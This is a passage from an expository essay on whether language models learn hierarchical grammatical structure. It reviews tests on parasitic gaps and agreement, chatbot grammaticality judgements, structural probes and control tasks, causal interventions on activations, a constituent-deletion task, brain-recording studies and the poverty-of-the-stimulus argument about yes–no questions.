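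Scores that far below chance suggest that something other than grammar is at work. *You* is a very common word, and *annoy you* is a common phrase, so a model could favour *you* even if it had learned something about gaps. Lan and colleagues therefore also used a measure called difference-in-differences. It asks whether the filler strengthens the preference for a gap, even if the preference for *you* remains stronger. With invented numbers:

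| Context | Surprisal of *you* | Surprisal of *soon* | Preference for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know who John's talking to is going to annoy … | 2 bits | 8 bits | −6 |
| I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy … | 1 bit | 11 bits | −10 |

This model fails the direct test, because *you* is more probable than *soon* after *who*. But the filler has shifted the relative probabilities of the two words by 4 bits in the right direction, so the model passes on difference-in-differences. Most of the real models also did better on this measure than on the direct test, and GPT-2 rose from 5.6 to 68.8 per cent on parasitic gaps. But only GPT-3 and GPT-J had convincingly high scores, and Lan and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 was trained on as many words as a child would hear in about 10,000 years.

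Lan and colleagues then added 200 example sentences, simpler than the test items, to English Wikipedia text and retrained one of the smaller models on it. On difference-in-differences, the model improved from 56.7 to 97.2 per cent for across-the-board movement and from 14.4 to 65.5 per cent for parasitic gaps. On the direct test of parasitic gaps, it improved only from 1.3 to 5.3 per cent. They tentatively infer that the model had failed at least partly because ordinary text contains too few examples. The result comes from a single training run, but it helps their case about what children could learn from the language they hear. It also counts against the impossibility claim, since a network that predicts strings learned most of the across-the-board pattern from a small number of added sentences.

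Some of the failures may be due to ambiguous test sentences. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, point out that *John's talking to* can also mean "John is talking to", which leads the reader towards a different structure. They retested GPT-2, first without those items and then on new sentences such as *I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon*.

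| Test sentences | Number of items | Direct test (%) | Difference-in-differences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,064 | 5.6 | 68.8 |
| Without the ambiguous items | 5,760 | 7.0 | 72.9 |
| New sentences | 10 | 60.0 | 80.0 |

Removing the ambiguity made little difference. The large jump comes from ten new sentences in which the word that wrongly fills the gap is always a name, such as *Anna*, whereas before it was sometimes *you*. A name is much less probable than *you* after *amuse* or *annoy*, so *soon* could be the more probable word in more sentences even if GPT-2 were no better at handling parasitic gaps. The difference-in-differences measure mostly corrects for this and shows only a modest improvement.

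Larger models do better, at least when researchers ask them for ratings. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 3 rate 80 sets of English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4 scored at or near 100 per cent on English parasitic gaps and 83 per cent on English across-the-board movement, but only 29 per cent on Norwegian across-the-board movement.

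The parasitic-gap test can detect a model that has only learned to leave the first gap empty. The real gap comes first in *Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?*, but the parasitic gap comes first in *the kind of dog which everyone who owns often takes to the vet*. Filling the real gap with *it* makes both ungrammatical, so such a model would get the second example wrong. The scoring is less clear, because Johnsen lists sentences with a filled parasitic gap as ungrammatical when describing the method but as generally well formed when discussing the results. *Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?* is certainly grammatical.

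### Ruling out linear shortcuts

Passing a minimal pair shows that a model prefers the right sentence, but not why it does. Lan and colleagues cite work by Kodner and Gupta (2020) and by Vázquez Martínez and colleagues (2023) showing that clearly inadequate models can pass minimal-pair benchmarks. BLiMP, one such benchmark, includes tests of agreement between a determiner and its noun, and a model needs only a table of word pairs to prefer *these books* to *these book*.

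The accordion question has the same weakness. *Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?* contains the rare pair *that being*, while the correct question contains the common pair *that is*. A model that only tracked how often words appear next to each other might assign the correct question a higher probability without having any rule for forming questions.

Johnsen's question test has a different problem. It compares *Will the boy who is crying go outside?* with *Had the boy who is crying will go outside?* But the linear rule, "move the first auxiliary to the front", would produce *Is the boy who crying will go outside?* There is no *had* in the original statement, so no one following the linear rule would put it at the front. GPT-4's perfect English score shows that it can recognize a bad question, but not that it has rejected the linear rule. (Johnsen gives its Norwegian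 score as 78 per cent in one place and 100 per cent in another.)

Better tests include sentences for which the shortcut and the structural rule make different predictions. This table shows which verb each of three agreement rules predicts. The correct verb is always *are*.

| Subject | Nearest noun | First noun | Main noun of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | is | are | are |
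| The tailor's keys | are | is | are |
| The tailor's keys to the cabinet | is | is | are |

*The keys to the cabinet* is the classic test item, but a model could pass it by making the verb agree with the first noun. A model using either linear rule would fail on the last subject in the table. A good test would also use nonsensical sentences made of real words, as Gulordava and colleagues did, so that meaning gives no clue to the correct verb form.

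Putting enough words between a filler and its gap can rule out an n-gram explanation for a model's sensitivity to the filler. Wilcox and colleagues added words after the filler, as in *I know what without thinking the businessman showed to the guests after lunch*. Their baseline was a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. Before *to*, those four words are *thinking the businessman showed*, whether the sentence began with *I know what* or *I know that*. The 5-gram model's surprisal at *to* must therefore be the same in both cases, but the neural models' surprisal differed.

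A network with a longer memory could still use a crude rule. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass difference-in-differences by making *soon* more probable and *you* less probable whenever *who* has appeared anywhere in the sentence. A sentence like *I know who left and that John is going to annoy you soon* would expose this rule, because *who* is present but *annoy* still needs an object. Island tests work similarly, since they include a filler but put the critical words where the filler can't license a gap.

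Together, these designs rule out the obvious shortcuts for agreement and simple gaps. Like the accordion sentences, they can't rule out every possible linear rule, because someone can always patch a rule to fit the results. But such patches become less plausible as the same model succeeds with new words, longer distances and different constructions. The evidence for structure-dependent rules is much weaker for parasitic gaps, where the tests of probability produced mixed results and Johnsen's better results come from ratings.

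### Asking the model

Companies usually don't let outsiders see the probability their strongest models assign to a given sentence, so researchers often ask the model whether the sentence is grammatical. Dentella and colleagues did this with three models in 2023 and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards answering yes. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied in 2024 with *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They tested models on the same materials using probabilities and found that the models did well.

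Both results can be right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot answers "yes" to grammatical sentences with a probability of 0.9 and to ungrammatical ones with a probability of 0.7. If researchers record only its most likely answer, that answer is always "yes", and half of the items are marked correct. But in every pair, "yes" is still more probable for the grammatical sentence. The chatbot's constant bias toward "yes" distorts judgments of single sentences but cancels out when two sentences are compared.

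Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical also tests more than its grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model that has never seen the word *grammatical*. It could have learned the same grammar as any other model and still be unable to answer the question. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, gives some evidence that real models can learn grammar without being able to answer questions about it. Models that have only been pretrained seem unable to judge grammaticality explicitly, although their probabilities distinguish good sentences from bad ones. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, these models also struggled to produce ungrammatical sentences on request. Further training on a small set of instructions seemed to help, even though the set contained no judgments of grammaticality.

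Asking a chatbot to judge sentences can also lead researchers to overestimate how well it follows a rule. The chatbot may have read many linguistics textbooks, so it could recognize a famous type of ungrammatical sentence without following the rule when it writes.

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, make the strongest claims from prompting. They gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and later repeated each prompt three times. It handled the first few, such as counting the letter *r* in *strawberry*, but then made a series of mistakes:

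- When they asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it wrote a strange but grammatical one. On another attempt it offered *Who did who see?*, which is a possible question.
- It accepted *The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John*, which is missing a verb.
- It accepted *Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have*, which makes no sense as a comparison.
- It correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences in a list of 16, but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones.
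- It put only one of ten partly acceptable sentences in the right category.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that the model has no firm grasp of hierarchical structure, but they acknowledge that their sample is small and that they have no scores from people. The missing scores matter a lot, because people often fail to notice a missing verb in nested clauses, and many at first accept comparisons like the one about Beijing, which are a well-known illusion. The model was also marked wrong for rejecting *John likes Mary's picture of himself*, which many textbooks mark as ungrammatical, and *Jimmy expected himself to win Saul*, which is fine only if Saul is a prize.

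Lupyan mainly objects that using a language and analysing it are different skills. Murphy and colleagues asked for a tree of the sentence about the doctor, but Lupyan's five-year-old speaks very well without being able to draw one. In an informal experiment, Lupyan also asked people and GPT-5 to write grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible. Raters found the two sets about equally meaningless, which suggests that a newer model can separate grammar from meaning, at least when asked to write.

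This is a good reply to the argument from trees. But Lupyan also says that if a model can pass for a person in conversation without conforming to Chomsky's recent theory, "so much the worse for minimalist syntax". That doesn't follow, because ordinary conversation contains very few parasitic gaps, and a system could sound fluent while getting them wrong.

Futrell and Mahowald also object to one of the prompts, in which the model has to pretend that *glart* can refer both to a group of aliens and to the action of pleasing, and then judge whether *Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts* is grammatical. The intended answer is no, because the string has one word too many. Futrell and Mahowald say that, even as professional linguists, they aren't sure how to answer, since the prompt doesn't specify how the new verb works. They nevertheless tried it on newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended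 answer, but added that the answer might change if the verb's subject and object had different roles from those of *please*. The string they print is one word shorter than the original, so they may have asked a slightly different question. They don't recommend testing models with single prompts in any case, and the retest shows little more than that one failure in 2025 was not a permanent limit.

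Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes reached a much more favourable conclusion with an earlier OpenAI model, o1. Pohl reports in an article for the University of California that they gave several versions of ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 120 complex sentences. The models had to analyse each sentence, say whether it had a particular property, such as ambiguity or recursion, and draw its tree. For *Eliza wanted her cast out*, they had to find both the meaning that Eliza wanted someone expelled and the meaning that she wanted a plaster cast removed. The o1 model did significantly better than all the others.

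For recursion, the models also had to add another layer. Quanta Magazine's *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language As Well As a Human* gives an example from the 30 recursive sentences, which Beguš and colleagues wrote themselves so that a model could not have memorized the answers. The sentence is about an early astronomy that had not yet split from astrology, and the o1 model bracketed its subject as *the astronomy [the ancients [we revere] studied]*.

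It then added another clause, *who lived in lands we cherish*, straight after *revere*, and bracketed it as part of the clause *we revere*. The new sentence is grammatical, but the brackets are doubtful because the added clause describes the ancients, so it should be beside *we revere*, not inside it. Even so, the model found where the nested clauses begin and end, and put a new clause where the grammar allows one.

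These results don't really contradict those of Murphy and colleagues, who used a different model and gave it stranger tasks, such as producing sentences in which two grammatical mistakes cancel out. Success like o1's shows that a system trained largely on text can work out hierarchical structure when asked, which is hard to reconcile with a broad version of the impossibility claim. But because both studies tested explicit analysis, this success doesn't show that the model uses the same analysis to choose its next word.

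### Why probabilities and judgments diverge

A sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because few people would want to say it. Hu and colleagues express this with a formula:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Here s is a string, m is a message someone might want to convey, and g records whether they convey it grammatically. The sum runs over all messages and both values of g.

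Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 is meant to say that the moon emerges, and one in a million that several moons emerge. Suppose also that people mistakenly leave the *-s* off *emerges* one time in 100. With these invented numbers, *The moon emerge* has a probability of about 1 in 100,000, while the grammatical *The moons emerge* has a probability of about 1 in a million. The ungrammatical string is ten times as probable because we have only one moon and so rarely mention several. GPT-2 also gives the ungrammatical string the higher probability.

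A good minimal pair keeps the message the same. *The moon emerges* and *The moon emerge* are both about one moon, so the rarity of the message affects both equally, and any difference in probability comes from the mistake. Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair tended to rise and fall together, as they should if both depend on the same message. When the models' probabilities for the two sentences differed greatly, people also tended to rate the sentences very differently.

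Leivada and colleagues object that people don't need a comparison to tell that a sentence is ungrammatical. They argue that if probabilities reflect grammaticality, a threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

No threshold on raw probability can separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings, even in a model that has learned the grammar perfectly. Suppose an ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a billion. At most a billion strings can be at least that probable, because the probabilities of all strings add up to 1. If the language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, nearly all of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical string.

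Correcting for sentence length and word frequency only partly solves the problem. Hu and colleagues mixed grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and tried five ways of scoring them. With the best one, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75 per cent of the time. The models got about 80 per cent of the matched pairs right. Matching therefore helps only a little, and the remaining errors can't all come from badly matched messages.

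Leivada and colleagues are wrong to treat the lack of a threshold as evidence that a model hasn't learned grammar. But they do point to a real difference. People can recognize both that *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* is grammatical and that nobody would normally say it, whereas a single probability combines these two facts. A model might represent them separately in its activations, but we can't tell from its probabilities alone whether it does.

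## What is found inside the models

Test sentences can't rule out every linear rule, so researchers also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes when making a prediction. They look for a record of which words belong together, then alter the activations to see whether the prediction changes.

### Finding a tree in lists of numbers

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for dependency trees in two networks, ELMo and BERT. ELMo has recurrent layers that read text in both directions, and BERT is a transformer that learned by filling in missing words. Neither network was trained on dependency trees.

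Their idea was to treat a tree as a set of distances. In *Stripes on the suit look blue*, the root is *look*. *Stripes* and *blue* depend on *look*, *on* depends on *stripes*, *suit* depends on *on*, and *the* depends on *suit*. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, and it can differ a lot from their distance in the string:

| Words | Distance in the string | Distance in the tree |
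|---|---|---|
| suit, look | 1 | 3 |
| stripes, look | 4 | 1 |
| the, blue | 3 | 5 |
| stripes, blue | 5 | 2 |

Anyone who has all the tree distances can redraw the tree by joining every pair of words at a distance of 1, but the distances don't show the direction of the links.

At each layer, the network represents word i as a list of numbers, h_i, with 1,024 numbers in ELMo and in the larger version of BERT. The list has to encode the word's meaning and much else, so the distance between two whole lists need not have anything to do with syntax. The probe is a matrix B that turns each list into a new one, in which every number is a weighted sum of the old numbers. Hewitt and Manning wanted a B such that

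‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between word i and word j

To compute the left side, subtract one word's list from the other's, multiply by B, square the resulting numbers and add them up. A perfect B could turn the six words of the example into these lists:

| Word | List after multiplying by B | Links from the root |
|---|---|---|
| look | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| stripes | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
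| on | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| suit | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| the | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 |
| blue | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Each of the five links has its own place in the list. *Suit* and *look* differ by 1 in three places, so their squared distance is 3, which equals their distance in the tree. Ordinary distances could not fit a word with three direct neighbours, because each pair of neighbours would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of it. Hewitt and Manning chose squared distances because they worked better in practice.

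They found B as follows:

1. They ran the network on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection that comes with a syntactic analysis of every sentence, and recorded the activations.
2. They computed the squared distance for every pair of words in each sentence and adjusted B to bring it closer to the tree distance. The network itself stayed fixed, and the same B had to serve for all sentences.
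3. For new sentences, they used only the activations and B. They drew the tree whose links had the smallest total distance and counted how many of those links were correct.

They also trained a second matrix so that the squared length of each word's new list matched the word's distance from the root. This gives the direction of each link, since the word further from the root is the dependent one.

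| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word lists before it takes context into account | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Linking each word to the next, without a probe | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's design with a random recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first recurrent layer | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

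The random layer is the most useful baseline because it mixes information from different words as ELMo does, but without having learned how. Its trees were mostly the plain left-to-right chain with simple changes. Training the layer raises accuracy by 17 percentage points. Even in the best case, about one link in six is wrong. Restricting the new lists to 64 or 128 numbers did not make the trees less accurate, so a small set of numbers is enough to represent them.

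Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* applies the probe to agreement. In four example sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb, the subject and verb stayed close together in BERT's word vectors after the probe transformed them. The trees built from these distances had mistakes that no parser would make, such as attaching *the* to a verb. When Hewitt replaced the verb with its ungrammatical plural form, it mostly stayed close to the singular subject, so the closeness can't come only from matching a verb with a noun of the same number.

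In *Emergent Linguistic Structure in Artificial Neural Networks Trained by Self-Supervision* (2020), Manning, Clark and colleagues combined the structural probe with a study of attention. They found that some of BERT's attention operations specialize in particular grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object.

### Control tasks

A successful probe may not show that the network uses syntactic structure. The probe may have learned the syntax from the annotated trees that researchers trained it on. Or the activations may contain information about syntax that the network doesn't use.

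Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the first doubt by giving probes a meaningless control task of the same form. For dependency links, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary to link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If *suit* links to the last word and *the* links to the first, then in *Stripes on the suit look blue* the correct answer is *blue* for *suit* and *stripes* for *the*. Knowing English doesn't help, so a probe can do well only by memorizing each word's assignment. For parts of speech, they gave each word a random label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

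| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | Small neural network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The probes all took ELMo's activations as input. A bilinear probe scores each pair of words using weighted products of their activations. The probes that are small neural networks are more flexible, and one of them learned random links between words slightly better than real ones. Its score of 92.3 per cent is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

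A high control score shows only that a probe could have memorized its answers. Memorizing words would help a lot with parts of speech, since *suit* is usually a noun, but much less with dependency links, because *suit* depends on different words in different sentences. Hewitt and Liang didn't test the structural probe, but the first row of its results shows that it could not produce the trees from what it had learned about individual words alone. It got only 26.8 per cent of the links right from ELMo's word vectors without context, even though these identify each word very well.

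Neither these baselines nor the control tasks address the second doubt, which is whether a network uses a given piece of information. To find out, researchers have to change that information.

### Changing the activations

Subject-verb agreement is a simple case because the network has to carry only one fact, singular or plural, from the subject to the verb. Lakretz and colleagues (2019), in *The Emergence of Number and Syntax Units in LSTM Language Models*, switched off single units in an LSTM and tested its agreement. Two units, one for singular and one for plural, carried most of the information over long distances. Other units, separately found to track syntactic structure, partly controlled these two. This is evidence against the network using the rule "agree with the most recent noun", which would not need such control.

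*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) shows that changing the part of BERT's activations that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural predictably affected the model's choice of verb form. This information was at the subject's position in the first layer and had moved to the verb's position by the last.

Linguists have long held that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions involve the same kind of dependency, between a filler and a gap. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether language models treat these constructions alike. It used Pythia models, which are transformers trained to predict the next word, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

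Their sentences come in pairs. *I know who the man liked* can end there, so the next token should be a full stop. *I know that the man liked* still needs an object, such as *him*. Boguraev and colleagues ran the model on both and took the activations at the same position and layer, s from the sentence with *who* and b from the sentence with *that*. They then replaced b with

b + (s·a − b·a)a

Here a is a direction in the space of activations, and s·a measures how far s extends along it. The formula replaces b's value in that direction with s's value and leaves the rest of b unchanged. For example, if b = (1, 5), s = (4, 2) and a = (1, 0), the result is (4, 5). In a real model, a combines thousands of coordinates, so it has to be learned. Boguraev and colleagues kept the model fixed and adjusted a until the swap made the model continue the *that* sentence as if it contained *who*.

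Success on the kind of sentence a direction was learned from shows only that such a direction exists. The important test was to learn a direction from six constructions and apply it to the seventh. For instance, a direction learned without any clefts should still work on *It was the boy that the man liked* and its partner *It was clear that the man liked*. The seven constructions were embedded questions after *know*, embedded questions after *wonder*, ordinary questions, relative clauses, clefts, pseudoclefts like *Who the man liked was…*, and topicalization, as in *Actually, the boy the man liked*.

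The first control was agreement, which also connects distant words but has no gap. The second compared verbs that need an object, like *liked*, with verbs that don't, like *ran*. The possible continuations were again *him* and a full stop, so a direction that merely made full stops more likely would have affected this control too. In single-clause sentences, the effect on the filler–gap constructions was significantly larger than on either control at every position tested, even for constructions left out of training.

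The sharing was uneven. The direction worked better when the sentences were both about people (*who*) or both about things (*what*), although standard theories say that animacy makes no difference to the structure. Rare constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned on other constructions, as if the model had learned the common ones first and reused what it had learned. There were two exceptions. Topicalization is rare but benefited little, and directions learned on relative clauses, the most common of the seven constructions, helped little with the others. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how different these constructions are from the rest. This is plausible, but with only seven constructions it is easy to find an explanation after seeing the results.

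Results were weaker for longer sentences. Directions learned from one-clause sentences worked on the first few words of two-clause sentences, before there is any sign of a second clause. The effect dropped at the first verb and recovered by the second verb, near the gap. A fully general rule would apply to the filler the same way however many clauses separated it from the gap.

All the sentences came from English templates, so the results might differ on natural text. More importantly for this dispute, a single direction can't represent a tree. It may record only that a filler has not yet been matched with its gap, and even Chomsky's three-state machine can retain one fact over any distance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models form abstract categories, covering constructions that share few words, than that they represent hierarchy.

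Eisape and colleagues (2022) come closer to testing hierarchy in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*. Their probes extract a partial syntactic analysis from a model's activations as it processes a sentence. For ambiguous openings, these analyses predicted which continuation the model would rate as more probable, and changing the activations to fit a different analysis changed those probabilities. These results connect the structure to the model's choice of words, which the structural probe does not do.

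### Which kind of structure

Hewitt and Manning's probe targets dependency trees, so its success is evidence for hierarchy but not for Merge. It also doesn't fully support any particular dependency grammar. Linguists disagree about details, such as whether a determiner depends on its noun or the noun on its determiner. Hewitt and Manning predicted distances between words partly to avoid such questions, since a network could differ from the annotators on these details and still have roughly the same distances.

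Other features found inside models are abstract without being hierarchical. Futrell and Mahowald cite work showing that some grammatical representations generalize across languages. In one of these studies, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in two models' activations that encode concepts like number, gender and tense. Many directions were the same in several languages. Removing only these shared directions left a classifier close to chance at identifying the concepts in any of the languages, and altering the shared directions changed the models' translations.

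This is hard to reconcile with an article in The India Forum by a biolinguist and a cognitive neuroscientist. *Beyond Big Data* (2026) claims that a language model treats each language as "a separate statistical distribution" and that any transfer between languages is an artefact of overlapping training data. The models may well have learned the shared directions because of such overlap, but a direction for "plural" that works in several languages is still a generalization over them. That generalization isn't a tree, though, because a word can be plural or past tense without being part of a sentence.

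### Deleting words

It is much harder to intervene in a person's brain than in a neural network, so comparisons between people and models usually start from behaviour. In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) used a task that both people and chatbots could do without any linguistic terms. They described a man called John who has a special way of speaking and says *she had* for *She had an idea*. They then asked what he would say for *We put some orders together*.

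The example fits many rules. John might be dropping the last two words, which would give *We put some*, or a noun phrase, which would give *We put together*. Liu and colleagues always deleted a constituent in the example, but never mentioned constituents or deletion.

In the first experiment, 30 native speakers of English and 30 of Chinese did 24 items, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) did 7,200 in each language. Both people and ChatGPT deleted complete constituents far more often than random deletion would. A second experiment used examples with any kind of constituent and produced similar results. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 behaved broadly like ChatGPT.

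People and ChatGPT also agreed on a subtler choice. Suppose the example deletes a noun phrase directly inside a verb phrase, but the noun phrase in the test sentence is inside a prepositional phrase, as in *for the future*. One can delete just *the future*, which is the same kind of phrase, or all of *for the future*, which occupies the same place in the verb phrase. People and ChatGPT both tended to delete the whole prepositional phrase in English but only the noun phrase in Chinese. Native Chinese speakers also tended to delete the whole prepositional phrase when they did the task in English.

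The match wasn't close everywhere. Liu and colleagues wrote some sentences with the same structure and word order in both languages. This is how often the deleted words formed a constituent:

| | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93 | 97 |
| ChatGPT | 87 | 43 |

ChatGPT's 43 per cent was still above chance, but less than half the rate for people.

To reconstruct whole trees, Liu and colleagues presented the same sentence many times with different examples and recorded which words were deleted. They illustrate the method with *John found the cat*. If people delete *the cat* 53 per cent of the time, *found the cat* 44 per cent and *John found* 3 per cent, then the tree (John (found (the cat))) accounts for 97 per cent of the deletions and the tree ((John found) (the cat)) for only 56 per cent. In the real data, the best trees accounted for about 80 per cent of deletions by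 both people and ChatGPT. These trees overlapped with linguists' trees much more than expected by chance.

Deletions like *found the cat* favour phrase structure over dependencies. In a dependency tree, *John* and *cat* both depend on *found*, so *found* together with everything below it is the whole sentence rather than just *found the cat*. Liu and colleagues compared their trees only with constituent trees, so they didn't test how well dependency trees would have matched.

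To test whether ChatGPT could have managed this without trees, Liu and colleagues trained a baseline LSTM on the deletion task alone, giving it information about each word and its position. After one example it was no better than chance, and in the first experiment it needed about 50 examples to match people and ChatGPT. This rules out a learner that starts with only words and positions. But ChatGPT had also read a vast amount of text, in which strings like *the cat* appear in many different places, unlike strings such as *orders together*. A pretrained model that stored common chunks without nesting them would have been a tougher baseline. Such a model should struggle with grammatical nonsense sentences, though, and ChatGPT still deleted constituents from these much more often than chance.

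The experiment therefore makes it likely that people and language models both rely on something like constituents when they generalize from one example, but it doesn't show that they find the constituents in the same way. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 covers 372 participants and reports the same tendency to delete constituents, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring*.

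Brain recordings have not yet shown which kind of tree people build. *Tree-Like Neural Codes for Syntax in the Human Brain*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports partial evidence that the brain represents syntactic trees the way artificial networks do. The effect appeared for dependency trees but not for constituent trees, which fits Hewitt and Manning's results better than those of the deletion task.

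### Prediction within and across phrases

Nai Ding, who worked on the deletion task, also worked with the neuroscientist David Poeppel on a study that critics cite as evidence of a deep difference between people and models. The Ernst Strüngmann Institute (2026) summarizes the study's conclusion as being that the brain is not a "next-word-prediction" machine. *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension* (Zou, Poeppel and Ding, 2025), a conference abstract, describes the experiments.

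Zou and colleagues measured the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in people listening to speech. For each morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning, they used the language model GPT-2 to estimate surprisal, which measures how unexpected the morpheme is in context. Brain responses generally vary with surprisal, and the researchers found that this relationship was significantly stronger for morphemes inside a phrase that had already begun than for morphemes just after a phrase boundary. In *The tailor mended the suit*, for example, the response should reflect the surprisal of *suit*, which continues a phrase, more strongly than that of *mended*, which starts one. The effect also depended on how certain the boundary was. Recordings from electrodes placed on the brains of people listening to English stories confirmed the findings.

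The Ernst Strüngmann Institute explains this as a compromise that gives up some accuracy to save effort. Because working memory is limited, the brain groups words into constituents and predicts more accurately within them than across their boundaries. If so, constituents affect what people expect from one moment to the next, which is good evidence for the basic psychological claim that speakers' minds build hierarchical structure.

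The boundary effect may depend on the speed of listening, because phrase boundaries seem to matter less when people have time to think. When the researchers asked people to guess the next morpheme, the surprisal values calculated from the guesses matched GPT-2's about as well at the start of a phrase as in the middle. The match was worse only at the start of a sentence, and even there the drop was smaller than in the brain recordings.

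The India Forum article says that people first build structure and then predict within it, while language models predict uniformly across the whole sequence, "without an intermediate structure-building stage". But the study used GPT-2's surprisal to measure how predictable each morpheme was, and this can't show how GPT-2 computed its predictions. A network can predict uniformly across a sequence and still track every phrase. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, for example, learned the phrases of artificial grammars from next-symbol prediction alone.

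The difference could also come from memory alone. A transformer can access every earlier token in its context at each step, so it gains nothing by predicting less carefully at a boundary. A listener can't do this. A language model could therefore build the same phrases as a listener but use them differently. That would make it a poor model of how people listen, but wouldn't show that it lacks hierarchy. *Beyond Big Data* grants that models can "at times approximate" structure, and says the deeper issue is whether structure limits what they can learn.

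## Whether a preference for hierarchy can be learned

A model trained on billions of words may follow hierarchical rules only because so much of its training text required them. The innateness claim is about children, who have less evidence to learn from. The best-known poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for innateness is about yes–no questions.

### The argument from questions

An auxiliary is a helping verb such as *is*, *can* or *does*. The argument runs:

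1. Nearly all the yes–no questions that children hear fit both the linear rule, "move the first auxiliary to the front", and the structural rule, "move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front".
2. Questions that separate the two rules, like the one about the accordion that is being repaired, are too rare for children to learn from, if they hear any at all.
3. Children adopt the structural rule anyway, and never try the linear one.
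4. So children have an innate preference for structural rules.

Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, give a version of this argument and accept that it is valid. But part of the innateness claim is that the preference is specific to language. A child born with a general preference for simple explanations, or a tendency to group items in any sequence, could satisfy step 4 without any inborn knowledge of grammar.

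The main evidence for step 3 is an experiment with children aged three to five, published by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama in 1987. An experimenter gave instructions such as *Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy*, and the child put the question to a Jabba the Hutt doll. The linear rule would give *Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?* The children made many mistakes, but Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, note that the mistakes usually fitted a structural rule. For example, a child might add an *is* at the front without removing one, as in *Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?* This mistake is ambiguous, because the extra *is* could be a copy of either of the others. Sentences with two different auxiliaries, such as *the boy who is happy can see Mickey Mouse*, avoid the problem. Ambridge and colleagues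 found in 2008 that children do occasionally make mistakes that fit the linear rule, so it is too strong to say that they never do, but the argument works nearly as well if they hardly ever do.

Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz challenged step 2 in 2002 by looking for the supposedly missing questions, and found examples in the *Wall Street Journal*, in literature and arguably in speech to children. Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang replied that the examples are too rare to affect learning much. Counting examples can't settle this alone, because nobody knows how many a child needs. A few might be enough for a child already considering both rules, but a child who had settled on the linear rule might dismiss them as slips of the tongue.

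Others accept that the deciding questions are rare but say that other sentences give children enough indirect evidence. In 2005, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen trained a model of adjacent word pairs on speech to young children. It usually rated correct questions as more probable than those that the linear rule produces, because *who is* is a common pair and *who watching* is not. Such a model would pass the accordion test for the same reason. In 2008, Kam and colleagues replicated the result for that type of sentence, but the model did poorly on related ones in English and Dutch. *Is the accordion that Ann is repairing out in the rain?*, for example, has no auxiliary right after *that* to indicate the answer. The original success therefore depended on a few common words and not on a rule for questions.

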